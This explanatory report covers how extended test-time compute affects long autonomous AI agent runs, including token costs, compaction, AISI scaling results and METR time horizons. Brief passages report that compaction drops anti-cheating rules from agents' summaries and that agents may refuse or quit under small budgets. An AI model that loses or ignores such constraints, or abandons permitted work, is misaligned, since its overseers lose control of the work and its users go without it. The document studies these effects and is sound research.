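# Extended test-time compute and the completion of long autonomous AI tasks

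## What happens when an AI agent is left to work for hours?

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly calls the model, runs the commands it outputs and returns the results to it. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. An agent that can work for hours can use a lot of it, so someone has to decide whether it is worth the money. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which agents rebuild existing programs without access to their code. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page.

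### Tokens, context windows and reasoning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They write one token at a time. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude, the company's own model, predicts one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, so a response of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model. That is why people usually measure test-time compute in tokens, though the measure is rough. According to Anthropic, the method of splitting text into tokens introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than older Claude models did, so token counts from before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

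The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several novels. The window is also the model's entire working memory. The model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program must resend whatever the model needs to know.

Reasoning models write out a stretch of thinking before they answer. The thinking consists of ordinary tokens, so more thinking means more compute.

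Researchers were using extra computation to get better answers before agents could do much. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name test-time scaling for any gain that comes from extra computation during use, often with no change to the model itself. An early form was repeated sampling, which means putting the same question to a model many times and keeping an answer that passes a test or that most attempts agree on. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. In early 2025, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues) introduced a crude control called budget forcing. A reasoning model produces a special token when it finishes thinking. To make it think longer, the software suppresses that token and adds the word "Wait", after which the model continues and sometimes corrects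 itself. To cut the thinking short, the software inserts the token itself. Current products have effort settings, and people now want to prolong a whole run of work rather than a single answer.

### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools for it and tracks the state of the work.

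Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the model requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns output listing three failures. On the second, the model requests two files, and the harness returns their contents. On the third, the model edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. The fourth response contains no tool request, only a message to the user: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

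The agent's loop continues as long as the model's responses contain tool calls, and it ends with the first response that has none. A run of many hours is the same loop with far more turns.

### One long run

One of the programs in MirrorCode is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The agent gets gotree's documentation, some example test inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has a command line, a text editor, a tool that scores its code on the visible tests and another that submits the result. It has no internet access.

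The instruction for a task like this is short. Agents in a different benchmark, *TestSuiteBench* (2026), must "Reimplement a new, original codebase from scratch that satisfies the specification". The prompt also forbids downloads and requires a script that builds one self-contained executable. The agent decides everything else, from data structures to the order of work.

Agents asked to rebuild a program mostly write code and run the original to find out what it does. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild and sorted the commands of four of the models by type. Writing code took the largest share of turns, between 37.5% and 48.7% depending on the model. Running the original program on some input to see how it behaved took 22.6% to 34.1%, and reading files and listings took another 13% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868 commands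 per program and built up its code gradually, while GPT 5.4 issued a median of 17 and wrote nearly all its code in a single turn. Whether an agent actually works for hours therefore depends heavily on the model.

Claude Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an obscure case in a command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so this doesn't count as a solution, though Epoch AI reasonably calls it near-perfect. The more serious caveat is that gotree is open source and its code may have been in the model's training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed on others that did show signs. It thinks memorisation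 doesn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it helps.

The agent's closing message does not affect its grade when it submits its work. Epoch AI explains that the graders copy the code to a separate machine without the original program, then compare the two programs' output character by character on a set of tests, an average of 34% of which are hidden. Ordinary users rarely have hidden tests and may have little besides the closing message by which to judge the work.

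### Where the tokens go

A long run uses most of its tokens on rereading the earlier conversation rather than on thinking. Because the model retains nothing between calls, each call includes the whole conversation so far, so token use grows with both the number of calls and the length of each call, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out.

Suppose every turn adds *k* tokens to the conversation. After *n* turns, the model has processed *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* tokens, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. After 500 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation is half a million tokens long, but the model has processed about 125 million tokens.

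In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 500 real software bugs with eight models. Agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mainly because of the repeated input. (The paper calls the growth exponential, but with steady additions it is quadratic.) Providers reduce the price by caching, which means they store the work of processing text that the model has already read and charge much less when the model reads it again. Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Even at the lower price, cached rereading was the largest item in Claude Sonnet 4.5's bill in every phase of the work, ahead of the tokens that the model wrote, which are far more expensive per token.

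The same model spent 30% of its rounds exploring the code, 34% repairing it, 17% testing the repair, and about 10% each on setting up and closing down. The researchers also traced one run of 31 rounds. The amount the model had to reread rose slowly and steadily, with jumps when something new entered the conversation: an opened file, the output of a test, a new script, or the final summary. These were short repairs by models that are now old, and a 14-hour rebuild will have a different mix, but the amount of rereading still grows with the length of the run.

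### Compaction

A long enough run fills even a million-token context window. Harnesses get around this with compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the conversation reaches 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work, then replaces the conversation with a new one containing the summary and an instruction to continue. Files on disk stay as they were, but thousands of lines of code that the agent wrote may no longer be in its context, so it has to use tokens to reread them. Compaction also stops the quadratic growth, since no call can carry more than a full window.

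Salle and colleagues measured how much a run loses to compaction by forcing it early, at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Scores hardly changed for the two models that had million-token windows and enough compactions to judge. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark of reproducing research papers. More sophisticated methods, including saving the full conversation to a file for the agent to consult, did no better than the plain summary.

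Compaction affected rules more than scores. The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. These rates come from only two programs, with a language model as judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The mechanism is hard to dispute. The agent's progress is saved in files it can reread, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

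### Effort, budget and number of runs

"More compute" can mean a higher effort setting, a larger budget or more runs, and people often mix these up.

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before each answer or action. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, and developers can change the level mid-conversation. Claude's levels have the same names. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to Claude models up to Opus 5.5 on Amazon's cloud service, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low, always thinks at high (the default), and has no limit on the depth of its thinking at max. The guide describes these levels as soft guidance.

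A budget applies to the whole run. Developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set a maximum number of turns or dollars, and if they set neither, the run has no limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer limit, still in beta. The server inserts a running count of the remaining tokens into the model's context so that the model can wrap up before they run out, though it may still exceed the budget. If the budget is plainly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, the model may refuse the task or stop early with only part of it done.

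Budgets also differ in how tokens are counted, so a budget figure means little unless the reader knows which method was used. Anthropic's countdown includes each token once, when it first appears, however often the harness sends it again. The 500-turn run in the example above used half a million tokens by that method, but 125 million if every token the model processed is counted each time.

The number of runs is how many times the agent attempts the same task, each time from a clean start. MirrorCode's public leaderboard fixes all three controls: high effort where the model offers it, 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt, and three attempts. The experiments in the MirrorCode paper had no time limit, and one run lasted 19 days. Extra attempts cost more money but don't give any single attempt more time. With a fixed budget, a higher effort setting tends to produce more thinking per step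 but fewer steps.

### How a run ends

Most runs end because the agent stops. In the 1,800 runs that Yang and colleagues collected, the agent submitted its work voluntarily 98.1% of the time, although none of the rebuilt programs passed every test. The basic loop doesn't check the quality of the work before the run ends. Any response without a tool call ends the run, whether the agent is announcing a finished program or asking the user a question. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra's readiness to ask questions can make it stop when the user expected it to continue.

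An agent can also run out of time or turns. The six-hour limit in ProgramBench cut off 1.9% of the runs, nearly all of them by Claude Opus 4.6, and only one run reached the cap of 1,000 turns. Claude Code labels a run that hits its limit as an error, so a developer can tell it from one that the agent ended.

A run can also end when the work passes a verifier, which is a test or program that scores the work independently of what the agent says about it. If the work fails, the harness can send the agent back to continue. This suits mathematical proofs and software with good tests. In MirrorCode, the agent can check its code against the visible tests any number of times, but a perfect score on them doesn't end the session.

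Finally, the harness can fail. If a process crashes or a connection drops, the developer receives no result message, Anthropic notes. Such failures are more likely in longer runs. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a factory, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then waits three weeks for the delivery. To make recovery possible, the program records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it restarts from the beginning, skips the steps it has already completed and rebuilds its state from the record.

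## How much does a larger compute budget improve results, and where do the gains fade?

Most published scores come from a single token budget. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reviewed 61 papers, leaderboards and company documents and found that 42 gave no token limit. A model that fails under an unknown limit may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens. The researchers also gave models far more tokens than usual and recorded how scores rose as the models used them.

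### How AISI ran the tests

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They could run code on three of the benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check). They had no tools on the other two: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a language model grades against checklists that doctors wrote).

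McFadyen and colleagues added existing AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a small system to find a hidden string. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The newest model in either group was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

Each model attempted every task five times in each of two feedback conditions. Each run was capped at between 5 million and 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the puzzles and 100 million on the network attack. Both input and output tokens count toward these caps, and the conversation evidently counts again each time the model rereads it, since 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro come to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. The harness compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000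 tokens. Every model ran at high effort, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call.

Benchmarks normally accept one answer per run, but here an agent could submit up to 999. After each answer, the harness prompted it to refine that answer or try something substantially different. Without feedback, the agent always received the reply "Your answer has been saved." With oracle feedback, it learned whether its answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, it learned how many points it had earned. To stop agents from repeating themselves, the harness also ended a run when a separate model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. The cybersecurity tests were run only with feedback.

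### Reading the curves

To draw a curve, the researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when the agent first submitted a correct answer. The curve's height at a given number of tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. For benchmarks with partial credit, the height is the average score across runs, with each run counted as 0 until it first reaches its best score and as that score afterwards.

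A curve built this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It also takes its results for small budgets from runs that had large ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out in a note on measuring agents' abilities that these results aren't always comparable to those from runs with small budgets. An agent that expects to work for a day may choose a different strategy from one that expects to work for a week. The curve could therefore understate results at small budgets, which would make extra tokens look more valuable than they are. METR doesn't know how big this effect is in practice.

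McFadyen and colleagues needed a way to decide whether a curve was still rising when the tokens ran out. They used a growth rate at the cap:

*g* = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model has solved 60% of its tasks by 5 million tokens and 63% by 10 million, where the test ends. Dividing the 3-point gain from that doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives *g*, the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is roughly 10 points. If the curve kept that slope, the model would reach 73% at 100 million tokens. The researchers call growth weak when *g* is below 1 point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

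### What the extra tokens added

The table compares the highest budget in common use for each benchmark with the cap in AISI's tests. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except on HealthBench, which has its own scale. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the gap between the two budgets varies greatly across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
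|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the budget increased by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, that is a faster gain than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were also well short of a plateau on TerminalBench when they reached the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as software benchmarks with little to gain beyond typical budgets. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, but for TerminalBench it mostly reflects a high starting point.

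The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only twelve problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than a problem and a half. The gain also varied widely between models (±11 points), as it did on Humanity's Last Exam (±10). The problems are public, and the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

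On SWE-Bench Pro the models gave mixed results at the cap. Part of the flattening comes from agents that stop making progress before they run out of tokens. With feedback, only 0.3% of runs used up the budget, and the rest ended in a correct answer or in repetition. HealthBench scores flattened within the first 16,000 tokens for every model. The models may lack medical knowledge that more thinking can't supply, but McFadyen and colleagues also suspect that their harness and grading model contributed. The grading model was noisy, typically differing by about a quarter of the scale from scores that two stronger models agreed on.

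Gains lasted longest in cybersecurity. All ten models were still improving on the puzzles at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview), had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it was stuck at an early stage, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already got through most of the attack. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence of how capable a model is.

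AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same work, reports gains that look much larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The figures differ mainly because the comparisons start at different budgets. Public software leaderboards limit time or turns rather than tokens. McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits to tokens and got ranges of 0.9 million to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post starts near the bottom of those ranges, while the table above starts at the top, after most of the improvement has happened.

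The percentages in the blog post are almost certainly relative, though AISI doesn't specify. Humanity's Last Exam gained only 11.9 points starting from 64,000 tokens, so the reported 22% can't mean 22 points over a shorter stretch of the same curve. FrontierMath rose from about 51% to 62.5%, which fits a relative improvement of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, then 25% is about 13 points, since average scores on both software benchmarks ended near 66%. For work like SWE-Bench Pro, going from 1 million tokens to several million seems well worthwhile, but going from 16 million to 30 million seems to add very little with this harness and these models.

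### Why feedback matters

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit more answers raised its success rate by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback made no statistically clear difference to final success on TerminalBench (gains of 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without), FrontierMath (7.5 and 5.3) or HealthBench (15.7 and 12.7).

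Feedback probably helps most when an agent can't check its own work. An agent on TerminalBench can run what it has built and see whether it works, so feedback from the harness often adds little. On Humanity's Last Exam there is nothing to run, and a model that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to continue unless it is told the answer is wrong. In successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, agents with feedback took slightly more submissions to reach a correct answer than agents without it, which suggests that feedback kept them searching when they would otherwise have stopped.

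The number of useful attempts also varied by benchmark. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 90% of the gain from resubmitting came within three or four answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it took 12 or 13. On TerminalBench, feedback cut the number from 14 to 5, so even where it didn't change how many tasks agents eventually solved, it helped agents recognize sooner when to change their approach.

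How much of this carries over to ordinary use depends on whether a verifier exists. Software tests and proof checkers can repeatedly tell an agent that it is wrong, but a person who can do so for an exam question usually knows the answer already. For such questions, the gain without feedback is the fairer figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 8.3 points beyond the usual budget, compared with 15.5 with feedback. Even 8.3 overstates the benefit to a user, because the curve counts a correct answer anywhere in the run, and a user would have to pick it out from the others.

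In HealthBench, resubmitting raised the success rate by 14 points on average, but token budgets beyond 16,000 brought no further improvement. Presumably a few short answers fit within 16,000 tokens, so the gains from resubmitting came before that point.

### What newer models do with the extra tokens

Newer models scored higher at large budgets on nearly every benchmark. That could be because they solve tasks that older models can't, solve the same tasks more often, or need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these possibilities separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model unlocks, meaning that it solves them in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

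Reach improved on all six benchmarks where it could be measured, which exclude The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated chance of unlocking a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity puzzles and 25 on TerminalBench, but by under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench, with gains ranging from 10 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 60 on FrontierMath. On the cybersecurity puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks.

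Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a cybersecurity puzzle, half as many on HealthBench and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These comparisons are hard to interpret because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model had solved, the reduction on the puzzles shrank from fourfold to two-and-a-half-fold. They conclude that reach and reliability drive most of the improvement between generations. That seems right overall, although a two-and-a-half-fold reduction is not negligible. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

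AISI's blog post goes further and concludes that newer models gain more from additional compute. The evidence for this is strong on the cybersecurity puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models' curves rose more steeply once they had begun to solve tasks. It is absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the slope had little to do with the model's age. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It reports that the curves shift upward over time and that the largest useful budget grows, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

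MIRI also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to perform as well as one trained with the full amount. Easy tasks require a smaller multiple than hard, long ones, where larger models get more out of each token.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers an explanation, based on how models are trained, for why the largest useful budget would grow. Developers train reasoning models by letting them attempt many tasks and rewarding success. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task in training might stop benefiting from extra tokens at around 100,000, or it might keep improving at a million or a billion. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation and thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 lacked it. On this account, developers only began to master it within the past year, and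 perhaps only in some fields.

Tillman's definition starts from the task size below which 99% of the training compute was spent. It measures how many times beyond that size performance still rises, and how steeply. The 99% cutoff excludes the rare very long attempts, from which a model can't have learned much. The definition fits the early plateaus of Opus 4 and GPT-5 on FrontierMath, but outsiders can't test it properly because developers don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

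### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also asked how the compute that a task requires depends on its length. For each task, its researchers took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it and compared this with the time a skilled person would need. They had 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity puzzles of their own. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens = *c* × (human time)^*b*

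where *c* is a constant and the exponent *b* lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the longer task needs five times as many.

As a rule of thumb, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures rise faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies. Even with *b* at 1, a billion tokens for a 40-hour week would mean 25 million for an hour and about 400,000 for a minute. The rule and the fit agree only if *b* is at the upper end of its range and "thousands" can mean hundreds of thousands. It's best to treat both as a guide to the order of magnitude.

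AISI infers that long tasks inherently require more tokens, and that waste by agents is not the only reason they use so many, because the trend holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The inference is plausible, but the data include only tasks that some agent solved. They exclude long tasks that would have needed more tokens than the cap allowed, so the true exponent could be higher. AISI also warns that individual tasks scatter widely around the trend and that it has tested only software and cybersecurity tasks.

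A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, was never completed by a model with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under a cap of 2.5 million, whatever its ability. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

A larger compute budget improves results enough to change estimates of how capable agents are. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate (AISI uses 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On the cybersecurity puzzles, the best models' time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

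A larger token budget also makes progress appear faster. AISI had earlier estimated, with the 2.5-million-token cap, that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months. For models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time is more than a third shorter. METR's note quotes AISI's earlier explanation that without the low cap, success rates are so high "that time horizons become impossible to calculate". A tight budget keeps a benchmark useful for ranking models but underestimates all of them.

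Many software benchmarks stop a run after it has spent $1 to $10, according to Epoch AI, and that limit would have ended the gotree run very early. MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, allows far larger budgets, and the experiments in its paper allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. AISI cites one recent model that used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

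A large budget wasn't enough by itself. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The benchmark's developers, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, said leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, but we can't tell from its scores what effect the extra nine billion had, because the set of programs and the time limits also differ from those in the paper.

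### METR's time horizons

The best-known time horizons are METR's, which mostly concern software and use a success rate of 50%. METR originally gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, so that the budget wouldn't affect the result. This works when the curve flattens at a reasonable cost but, as METR acknowledges in its note, not when the curve never flattens. Several of AISI's curves were still rising when they ended. In such cases, the measured horizon depends on where the evaluator decided to stop.

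METR published its latest results for current public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It has added tasks that take people far longer than those in its original set. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By AISI's rule of thumb, tasks that long need about a billion tokens each. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations already use hundreds of millions of tokens, and the institute has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

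Time-horizon estimates at these lengths have been imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly every task in the set, so few were left that could distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. The human completion times were also uncertain. The task set described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

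An outside reanalysis suggests that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's calculation to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

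Equal multiples of the horizon can also represent different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with task length outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder.

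All of these horizons come from tasks with checkable results. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AISI suspects that extra compute also helps less where feedback is missing, late or noisy. Its largest gains came in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can often find its own mistakes.

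### Larger tasks and better odds

A larger compute budget may let an agent complete a larger task, or it may improve the agent's odds of completing the same task. These gains look alike on a benchmark curve, but strictly speaking, only the improvement in odds has diminishing returns.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, each twice as long as the one before, and an agent always succeeds if it has a million tokens for every hour of human work. Each doubling of the budget then adds exactly one solved task, and the last task takes more tokens than the other nine together. The agent needs the same number of tokens per hour of human work throughout, even though the returns seem to collapse on a chart of tasks solved against tokens used. An employer who pays people by the hour faces exactly the same curve. AISI similarly explains that its own curves rise so smoothly because each larger budget lets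 agents complete some longer tasks.

Suppose an agent has a single two-hour task. It succeeds 50% of the time with 1 million tokens, 60% with 10 million and 70% with 100 million. Because the task stays the same, each extra 10 points takes ten times as many additional tokens as the last. One measure in METR's note is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In tokens, that rises from 2 million per success to about 17 million and then 143 million.

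That could still be worth the money. In its note, METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a process that never fails needs no one to watch it. METR suggests measuring reliability by −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This gives 1 at 90% success and 2 at 99%, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds 1.

Dividing the agent's cost by the hours of human work it replaces is a simple way to tell the two kinds of spending apart. The gotree run cost $251 and replaced 2 to 17 forty-hour weeks of work, which comes to between about 40 cents and $3 per hour. That is very little compared with an engineer's wages, and although the total was far above the $10 at which one benchmark stops, most of it was spent because the job was large.

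In AISI's cybersecurity results, the extra tokens from a larger budget seem to have gone partly to longer tasks and partly to reliability. A budget twenty times as large made the horizon seven times as long, so the token cap per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million. If task length had been the only obstacle, a power law with an exponent of 1 or less would have predicted a horizon at least twenty times as long. But the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. That requirement roughly accounts for the remaining factor of nearly three. The split is only approximate because the token figures are caps rather than actual use and the horizons come from fitted curves. AISI's published breakdown into reach and reliability compares models rather than budgets, and AISI lists a paper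 that breaks down the curves themselves as forthcoming.

METR's note proposes comparing agents with people by their expenditure horizon, the largest sum at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money to spend. On most tasks today, METR expects agents to gain a lot from the first few dollars and then improve more slowly, while people start slowly and keep improving, so their performance curves eventually cross. Finding the crossing point requires full curves for both, but it is often hard to get more than one point on the human curve.

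## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

Agents succeed on most short tasks and fail on most long ones. A time horizon is the task length at which their success rate falls to a chosen level. The simplest explanation for this decline is that a longer task has more steps, and any of them can go wrong.

### Small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It completes two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. To find the length of task that it completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

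*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, a tenth of the error rate, the figure is about 693 steps. When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, the task length an agent can complete at a given success rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to its error rate.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step score, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. For time horizons to keep doubling, the error rate per step only has to keep halving.

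The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict it.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, instead measured a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

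On this model, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀), where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting that to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given how noisy the estimates are.

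The ratio is also below a third for most newer models. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The half-life model predicts 44 minutes for the second figure. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's newer set of 228 tasks, and the curves for 19 of 20 models imply a ratio of a quarter or less. However, a model's ratio depends a lot on the tasks and the fitting method. For GPT-5, METR's figures give 0.18, while Zhao's fit to METR's older tasks gives about 0.29.

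Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, *k*, to the half-life model:

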